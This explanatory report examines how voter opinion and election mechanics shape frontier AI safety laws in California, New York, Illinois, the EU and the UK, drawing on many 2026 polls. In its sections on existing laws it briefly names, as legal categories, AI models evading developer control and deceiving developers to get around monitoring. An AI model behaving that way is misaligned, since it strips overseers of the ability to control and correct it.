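# How Electoral Incentives Shape AI Safety Regulation in Democracies

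## Catastrophic-risk laws and how elections can affect them

Electoral incentives are politicians' reasons to do what voters will reward and avoid what they will punish. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety regulation requires the companies that build AI systems to limit the harm those systems can do. Large majorities want more AI regulation, but hardly anyone bases their vote on it, and the laws aimed at AI's worst possible harms are recent and narrow.

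In US polls, most people support more AI regulation, but few name AI as a top issue. In a survey of 1,330 US adults from February and March 2026, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of 1,012 likely voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country. Counting second choices, 4% named AI and 46% named the cost of living. Respondents could choose only two of sixteen issues, so AI may matter to some who didn't pick it. Still, a politician reading both polls would conclude that the public supports AI regulation but mostly votes on other issues. It is unclear whether worries about bills and jobs displace catastrophic-risk laws (crowding out) or help them pass (reinforcement).

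### What counts as catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, or of people losing control over AI. The usual example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Frontier regulation means law that binds the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to reduce that risk.

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have put almost identical definitions of catastrophic risk on the books. California's came first, in a statute known as SB 53, and AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

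- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as falls in share prices. Its threshold of fifty casualties is much lower than "mass death" suggests. Because the harm must come from a "single incident," the definition also leaves out harm that builds up slowly across many people, such as lost jobs or worsening mental health.

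Most AI law does not address catastrophic risk. State AI laws mostly deal with bias, discrimination or deceived consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Children's safety laws restrict what chatbots may do with minors, deepfake laws punish people who make or spread fake images and recordings of others, and hiring laws govern employers who use software to sort applicants. Copyright disputes concern whether developers must pay for the work they train on, and data center disputes concern land, water and electricity bills. Any of these laws can be strict and popular without addressing catastrophic risk. Echelon's respondents favored banning AI for everyone under about 16 by 68% to 18%, but such a ban would not stop an adult from using AI to help make a nerve agent.

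The risks these laws address have become more immediate since legislators began drafting them. In May 2025 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took a similar precaution over biological weapons two months later. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. Models are now considerably more capable, and companies give them long software tasks to complete on their own. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by the autumn of 2026 leaders of the frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation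 could catch up. President Donald Trump objected that a slowdown would benefit China.

### What the existing laws require

The three state laws apply to a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. At full speed, 30,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 39 days to do that much arithmetic. Only a handful of companies work at that scale. The laws place the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which they call large frontier developers.

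| Rule | Models or companies covered | Main duties | Incident reports | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk summaries with new models; protect whistleblowers | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Framework and risk summaries as in California; register with the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
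| Illinois SB 315 | Same | As in California, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can add others | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
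| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to take part | None in law; the institute tests models by agreement | None | None | November 2023 |

The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does then. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses only in-house. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to report.

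The reporting rule has a similar gap. Under its definition of a "critical safety incident", developers must report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control only if someone has died or been injured. They must also report catastrophic harm that has already happened. The only incident they must report before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

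The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and it is negligible for the leading developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further by barring large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. These conditions are administrative, though, and none of the three statutes lets officials block a model because it is dangerous.

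Illinois went furthest by requiring audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

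Elections can affect how these laws are enforced after they pass. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's law, and California, New York and Illinois all elect their attorneys general. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A successor with other priorities could neglect the unit even if the law stayed the same.

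The European rules are stricter on paper. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the Act covers more models, and its fines increase with the size of the company. European legislators also defined systemic risk more broadly than catastrophic risk, to include harm to fundamental rights and to society. Other parts of the Act have since been delayed. Britain has no frontier regulation in the sense used here. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since 2023, but developers take part voluntarily, and the binding law that ministers promised in 2024 has not yet replaced this system.

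### How an election can change the law

Elections can affect frontier AI regulation because voters replace lawmakers, lawmakers anticipate how voters will react, and campaigns set the agenda. The political scientists James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson distinguished replacement from anticipation in *Dynamic Representation* (1995), and the difference matters a good deal for AI.

**Voters replace lawmakers.** On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In Colorado's 8th district, Gabe Evans, a Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, lost to Manny Rutinel, one of the main authors of Colorado's AI Act, as Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Nothing in the article suggests that the district voted on AI, but voters who remove an incumbent over grocery prices also get the challenger's views on AI. Those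 views may not be the ones that safety advocates want, since Colorado's act concerned discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Elections also determine which party controls each chamber and picks its committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and which executives get a subpoena.

**Lawmakers anticipate voters.** Politicians who want to keep their seats try to act before voters punish them, so their beliefs about voters matter as much as what voters think. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' survey of senior congressional staff, asked in the spring which issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Each respondent could choose three, and 93% named inflation and the cost of living, while 6% named AI or data centers. Echelon's numbers two months later suggest the staff had read the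 public about right. A staffer who expects voters to care more about other issues has little reason to spend a boss's time on a frontier AI bill. But a politician may also act early for fear of being blamed after a disaster, even when few voters are paying attention yet. That motive is much harder to detect in a poll.

**Campaigns set the agenda.** Candidates choose what to talk about, reporters ask them about it, and the winners take office with promises to keep. Smith and colleagues observe in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that AI was rarely the headline issue in 2026. Data centers did feature prominently in major races, so campaigns mainly discussed the local effects of AI. Bracy describes a progressive wing, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that wants both to curb "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) and to halt new data centers.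 Scott Peters, a moderate Democrat, called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact".

### Pre-emption, the filibuster and the veto

An election can change who governs without changing the law, and in the United States this is mostly because of three procedures.

Pre-emption is a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters here because all the binding American rules are state laws. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so the three statutes amount to a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). State lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the US AI market at roughly 40%, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. A single act of Congress could override all three statutes, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

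President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order leads to disputes with the states but doesn't override their laws. Congress could do that, and members have drafted bills that would. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that the plan did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's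 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A vote for pre-emption could therefore make frontier regulation weaker or much stronger, depending on what else the bill contains.

The filibuster is the Senate practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a party with a smaller majority needs votes from the other party. This makes new federal frontier AI laws harder to pass. It also protects the state laws, because a party trying to pre-empt them would need the same 60 votes.

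Presidents and governors can veto bills. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier version of SB 53 in 2024. He signed a narrower version a year later. Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, has veto power until January 2029.

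## What voters say they want from AI regulation

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and majorities in both parties back nearly every safety rule pollsters ask about. Britons and Germans seem to feel much the same. The size of those majorities depends a lot on how the question is worded, though, and few pollsters have asked about the risks that frontier regulation covers. These polls all measure preferences, meaning the policies people choose when asked.

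### Concern about AI and its pace

In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was moving too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose "too fast" (76% to 54%). *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives nearly the same figure for February, 63%. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, so its majority doesn't come from pushing undecided people into an opinion.

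Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys that used random samples. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five, but the margins varied widely. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 people, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University's March telephone poll asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good; 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The ratio of negative to positive answers was more than five to one in Pew's survey and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's, and much of that difference is probably because Pew offered a middle answer.

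Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. When Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Opinion has also soured since 2021, when Pew found about two negative views for every positive one, although Pew then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition.

### Which harms worry people most

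A clean ranking is hard to get, because pollsters ask about different harms in different ways. The nearest thing comes from YouGov, which asked Americans how concerned they were about the effects of technology in general:

- misinformation: 84% very or somewhat concerned
- personal privacy: 83%
- children's development: 79%
- government surveillance: 76%
- a technology causing the end of the human race: 41%

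Respondents may have been thinking of phones and social media when they answered these questions, so the list is only a rough guide to their views on AI. In April 2026, Fox News asked voters whether AI mostly helps or hurts various parts of life. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% thought it hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. The split was 56% to 21% for job creation and 42% to 27% for the national economy. Worries about privacy therefore seem more common than worries about jobs, and both are more common than fear of human extinction.

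The order changes when pollsters ask what the government should do. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Smaller majorities said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, as did about half about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the top two.

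Voters rank human control level with jobs as a goal for government, even though they rank extinction well below privacy as a worry. These results are compatible because "human control" is hard to oppose and broad enough to cover both a person checking a hiring program's decisions and a company being able to shut down a dangerous model.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Frontier regulation addresses both concerns, but respondents worried about misuse could just as easily have been thinking of scams.

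### How many fear for human survival

Polls have found that anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of Americans worry that AI could end humanity. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk in another September poll, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the US magazine *The Argument* in May and June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

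Roser takes Quinnipiac's result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This interpretation is fair only if "a risk" includes very small ones. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" but would answer "no" if asked whether extinction was likely.

The 27% figure is the better measure of how many people expect a catastrophe, but the 73% figure is probably a better guide to how many would accept a law to prevent one, because people routinely pay to insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

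### Support for binding rules

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers frontier regulation most closely. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for tighter oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for it on 10–11 June. Most of the policy questions had respondents choose between two approaches or answer "not sure". The mandatory standards in the main question would require companies to put safety and security measures on their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The "no regulation" option made users responsible for any illegal activity. The ban would have barred systems more powerful than today's.

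| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The parties barely differed on the first choice, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans picking standards. Only 16% of voters supported pre-emption, which would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

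Pollsters with no stake in the matter have found similar majorities. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Respondents also chose safety over staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14% (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

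Most people do not want AI development halted. When a Quinnipiac poll offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concludes from a September poll that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

### How far to trust these polls

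Many of the most-quoted polls come from advocacy groups, and some of the questions are loaded. For example, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance by" developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, and 63% of adults answered yes. The next question was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The first question primes people for the second, which mentions no downside to such a requirement.

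The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a proposal from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

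Those findings seem to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's figure of 21% support for a ban, but the institute's own survey partly explains the difference. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but most of them prefer binding standards when that is an option. A politician who read only the polls about a ban would therefore overestimate the demand for one.

Support for a policy can depend on the alternative a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether to ban local data centers, using exactly the same words for the ban each time but changing the alternative. The ban won 57% to 21% against data centers with no AI-specific rules, but lost 38% to 47% against data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety rules. Those rules covered security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills or water, the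 usual subjects of local disputes. Either some of the hostility to data centers is hostility to unregulated AI, or the word "guardrails" reassures people whatever it refers to. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Opinions on who should regulate AI are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Respondents to the institute's survey preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. A December 2025 Fox News poll offered voters a longer list of overseers, and the tech industry narrowly came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%. The government options together still had a majority.

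**Agreeing with whatever is proposed.** Some people agree with almost any statement put to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures all come from agree-or-disagree questions. Between 82% and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. When the institute asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, support was lower, between 59% and 71%. The proposals differed too, so acquiescence can't explain the whole difference. Still, the 59% support for national-security testing is probably a better guide to support for a real bill than the 86% for an unspecified off switch.

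Poll results also depend on how much room respondents have to express doubt. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2026), 77% favored working toward an international treaty on large-scale AI, 22% were opposed, and only 1% gave no answer. When the AI Policy Institute asked about the milder idea of coordinating with other countries on standards, 55% were in favor and 26% against, leaving about 19% who took neither side.

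The AI Policy Institute recruited respondents from opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser left such polls out of his comparison, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and found 3%. The institute says that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. But the institute's findings on age differ from those of other polls. Its figures show concern about AI rising from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and older. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, and Fox found that young voters favored a careful approach more than the oldest voters did. The questions weren't the same, but the institute's figures for young voters deserve less trust than its totals.

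**Missing trade-offs.** Support for regulation tends to be lower when a question mentions a serious downside. In March, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, light regulation or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Light regulation was chosen by 43% and strict rules by 33%, while 23% were unsure. The Fox poll also mentioned China, and 8 in 10 voters still chose "careful" development over rapid advancement, though few people would object to being careful. The downsides in these questions fall on companies or the country. Voters were not asked whether they would accept more expensive services, a smaller pension fund or a worse free chatbot in return for safety, which are the kinds of sacrifices an opponent would put in an advertisement.

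### An experiment that makes people choose

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers show people two options whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer. After thousands of choices, they can work out how much each feature matters on its own, because the other features are balanced on average. Respondents never have to say outright that they care about safety, and they can't agree with everything because they must pick one of the two.

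For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then judged pairs of proposals for regulating it in each area. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

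Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap slightly understates the preference for safety because some pairs of proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose safety roughly six times in ten.

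That is a clear preference, but much milder than Quinnipiac's 81% to 14%. The difference arises partly because respondents had other features to weigh and because random clicking pulls the result toward 50%. The average also includes India, where the preference for safety was modest, and China, where it wasn't statistically significant. Still, six in ten may be closer to how people would judge a real bill, which always bundles several things.

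Lundgren and Tallberg found no left-right divide in these choices, and ideology did not predict general support for regulating AI either. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect their own lives had a stronger preference for safety. If preferences depend on these perceptions, opinion could shift quickly after a visible accident, a point on which Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power.

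An average over seven countries can hide a divide within one of them, and Americans seem to be dividing along political lines over the risks of AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. So far, the two sides differ much more in how alarmed they are than in which rules they would accept.

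The experiment also compared elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. Elites still leaned toward safety, but less strongly, and they were more supportive of putting governments in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg did not sample politicians. But legislators, their staff and the lobbyists they meet mostly fit the definition of elites, so the people drafting AI laws may be somewhat less cautious than voters.

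The biggest limitation for understanding views on catastrophic risk is the choice of topics. People's preferences for safety in workplace software, police surveillance or military AI are not direct evidence of their views on engineered pandemics or a model that escapes its developer, though military AI is the closest topic. The researchers also used quotas to match each country's population by age, gender and education, which is weaker than random sampling.

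### The United States, Britain and the European Union

Lundgren and Tallberg asked Americans, Britons and Germans the same questions. Germany represents the European Union here because it is the only member state they surveyed. Support for regulating AI was strong in all three countries, though slightly weaker in Germany. The preference for safety over innovation was stronger in these three countries than in the other four surveyed, and all three publics preferred governments to technology firms as regulators. Britons and Germans favored international rules, while Americans neither favored nor opposed them. Public opinion on AI regulation differs much less between the United States and Europe than the law does.

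In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, and only 29% were excited by them. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common and often occur in the same people, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Ipsos asked about products and services, though, so its figures reflect how people feel about using AI at least as much as what they want from the law.

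Question wording also matters in international surveys, because people can feel positive about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, although *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. Pew published its own 37-country survey the same month, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes considerable pessimism about jobs and inequality.

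Western publics also doubt that their governments can regulate AI well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes North Americans and Europeans as more skeptical than Southeast Asians, who trust their own governments most to regulate AI. Voters who want government rules but expect them to be badly written may give politicians little credit for passing them.

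## How much AI counts when people vote

Someone who wants strict AI rules can still vote for a candidate who opposes them, because they prefer that candidate's party or position on prices. An issue's salience is how much it affects a person's vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. Estimates of the share of voters for whom AI is salient in the 2026 midterms range from 1% to 56%. Both are probably accurate for the questions pollsters asked, but the 1% figure better indicates how many votes a position on AI can win.

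### Why 5% of voters can outweigh 70%

Suppose 70% of voters in a district support a safety rule for AI and 30% oppose it, but nobody would change their vote over it. A representative who votes against the rule loses no votes. Now suppose a sixth of the opponents, or 5% of all voters, will vote against anyone who supports the rule. A representative who supports it could now lose up to 5% of the vote and would still gain nothing from the 70%, so one who cares only about re-election will vote against it.

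The committed 5% are also more likely to find out what the representative did. Although campaign ads had discussed data centers all year, 46% of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood on them less than two weeks before the midterms, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). Voters probably know even less about candidates' positions on frontier regulation, which got far less attention.

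Voters can feel strongly about an AI issue without AI being their top concern. In the June poll by Echelon Insights, 44% of likely voters strongly opposed building an AI data center in their community, yet hardly anyone named AI as the biggest issue facing the country.

### Ranking issues and rating them

AI ranks low when pollsters ask voters to pick the most important issue, but does fairly well when they ask how much each issue mattered. Alex Lundry, who ran a tracker of local data center votes, compared several of these measures after the election in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), citing exit polls by NBC and the Associated Press and a survey by the firm TrueDot. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports post-election results from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, which Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm, described at a Newsweek event.

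| Poll | What it measured | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country | Artificial intelligence | 1%, or 4% with second choices |
| TrueDot, late October | Most important issue in the respondent's vote | Data centers | 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the respondent's vote | AI | 1%, last |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Weight in the vote | AI data centers | About 25% "crucial" |
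| NBC exit poll, November | Weight in the vote for Congress | AI and data centers | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| CBS exit poll, November | Weight in the vote | AI data centers | A major factor for over half |

A "most important issue" question makes voters pick one issue, while a "major factor" question lets them give weight to as many as they like. In the NBC poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter counted nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. Knowing that a voter calls AI a major factor therefore does little to predict how they would vote if they preferred one candidate on AI and the other on grocery prices.

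Other rating questions also produce high numbers. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was very important to their vote. In a survey described in Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents give up nothing by calling a plan important, and they have little obvious reason not to.

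The AP Voter Poll asked the same electorate which issue was most important and how much particular issues mattered to their vote. It covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 voters for all other issues combined. Yet about 1 in 4 called AI data centers crucial to their vote, fewer than said the same of corruption or the cost of living.

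Open-ended questions don't suggest answers to voters. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Economic issues were named by 29%, government ethics and reform by 9%, and immigration by 7%. Pew listed every answer that reached 4%, and AI was not among them. In Gallup's pre-election poll, the top issues were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

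Rankings of voters' concerns understate AI in some ways. A voter who blames data centers for a high electricity bill will probably answer "cost of living", and one who expects to lose a job to AI will answer "jobs and the economy". If both candidates promise lower prices, a voter may choose between them on a fourth or fifth concern. But accounting for these effects raises the importance of data centers and jobs much more than that of catastrophic risk. Few people who answer "cost of living" are likely to be thinking of an engineered pandemic.

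All of these polls are American, so they are no guide to how much AI weighs in a British or German vote.

### An experiment on question wording

TrueDot tested how much the wording matters by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked the follow-up question only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

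Apart from chance differences, the two halves differed only in the question they were given, so wording probably accounts for most of the 24-point gap. The first version is about how much influence data centers had, which implies that they had some, and many people go along with that. The second version makes it easy to answer "no". The exit polls offered a scale of importance, so their figures for data centers may be inflated in the same way.

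OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and has an obvious interest in showing that few people vote on data centers. That is a reason for caution about the 3% figure, although Cygnal and Echelon got similarly low numbers for AI. The sponsorship is less of a problem for the experiment, because OpenAI paid for both halves.

Another result from the survey suggests that some of the anger over data centers is about trust in politicians. When TrueDot asked respondents what had affected their vote, 28% said politicians weren't listening and 23% cited the data centers.

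### Whether data centers moved votes in 2026

About three-quarters of voters in the NBC, CBS and AP polls opposed a data center in their community, and restrictions won nearly everywhere they were on a local ballot. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents this opposition as part of the reason Democrats won. Some evidence supports that view. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

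Exit polls also show that most opponents of data centers voted Democratic (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the issue won Democrats those votes, because opponents would have leaned Democratic even if nobody had voted on it. Opposition to data centers was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans.

The Republicans in the CBS poll are more informative. Most of them opposed a data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. They could have punished their party over this, but party loyalty mattered more.

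Ohio's Senate race offers the best evidence that AI affects how people vote. Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers an issue against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and won by about five points. CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed data centers in their community backed Brown. But Brown also had large leads among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, and many voters must have belonged to several of these groups. An exit poll can't show which of these factors decided their vote.

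Lundry concludes that 2026 was an affordability election and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see. This fits the polls better than the idea of an AI election. In the TrueDot survey, 23% of respondents cited higher electricity bills as their worry about data centers, while 15% cited harms from AI. So only some of the voters who chose a candidate because of data centers were voting about AI.

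### Surveys that ask about hypothetical candidates

A more direct approach is to ask people whether a candidate's position would change their vote. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly warned against pre-emption, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the experiment. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district who took one of three positions:

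- making AI companies liable for harms to children
- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers

Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers assigned the party and the position at random. Each position's score was the share of respondents who said more likely minus the share who said less likely.

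Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting pre-emption hurt Republican candidates among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but it did not hurt Republican candidates in the rest of the country. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position wins votes.

Toscano and Stone themselves say that reports of vote-shifting need a grain of salt. Random assignment makes it fair to compare one position with another, but the outcome is still what people say they would do. There are several reasons to think they overstate it:

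- **The survey supplies the information.** Respondents learned one fact about a candidate and then answered a question about that fact. Real voters hear about dozens of issues and often don't know the candidate's position on AI.
- **"Less likely" can mean nothing.** A loyal Democrat who was never going to vote for a Republican can still say that a Republican's position on AI makes it less likely. That answer counts as much as one from a voter who would really switch.
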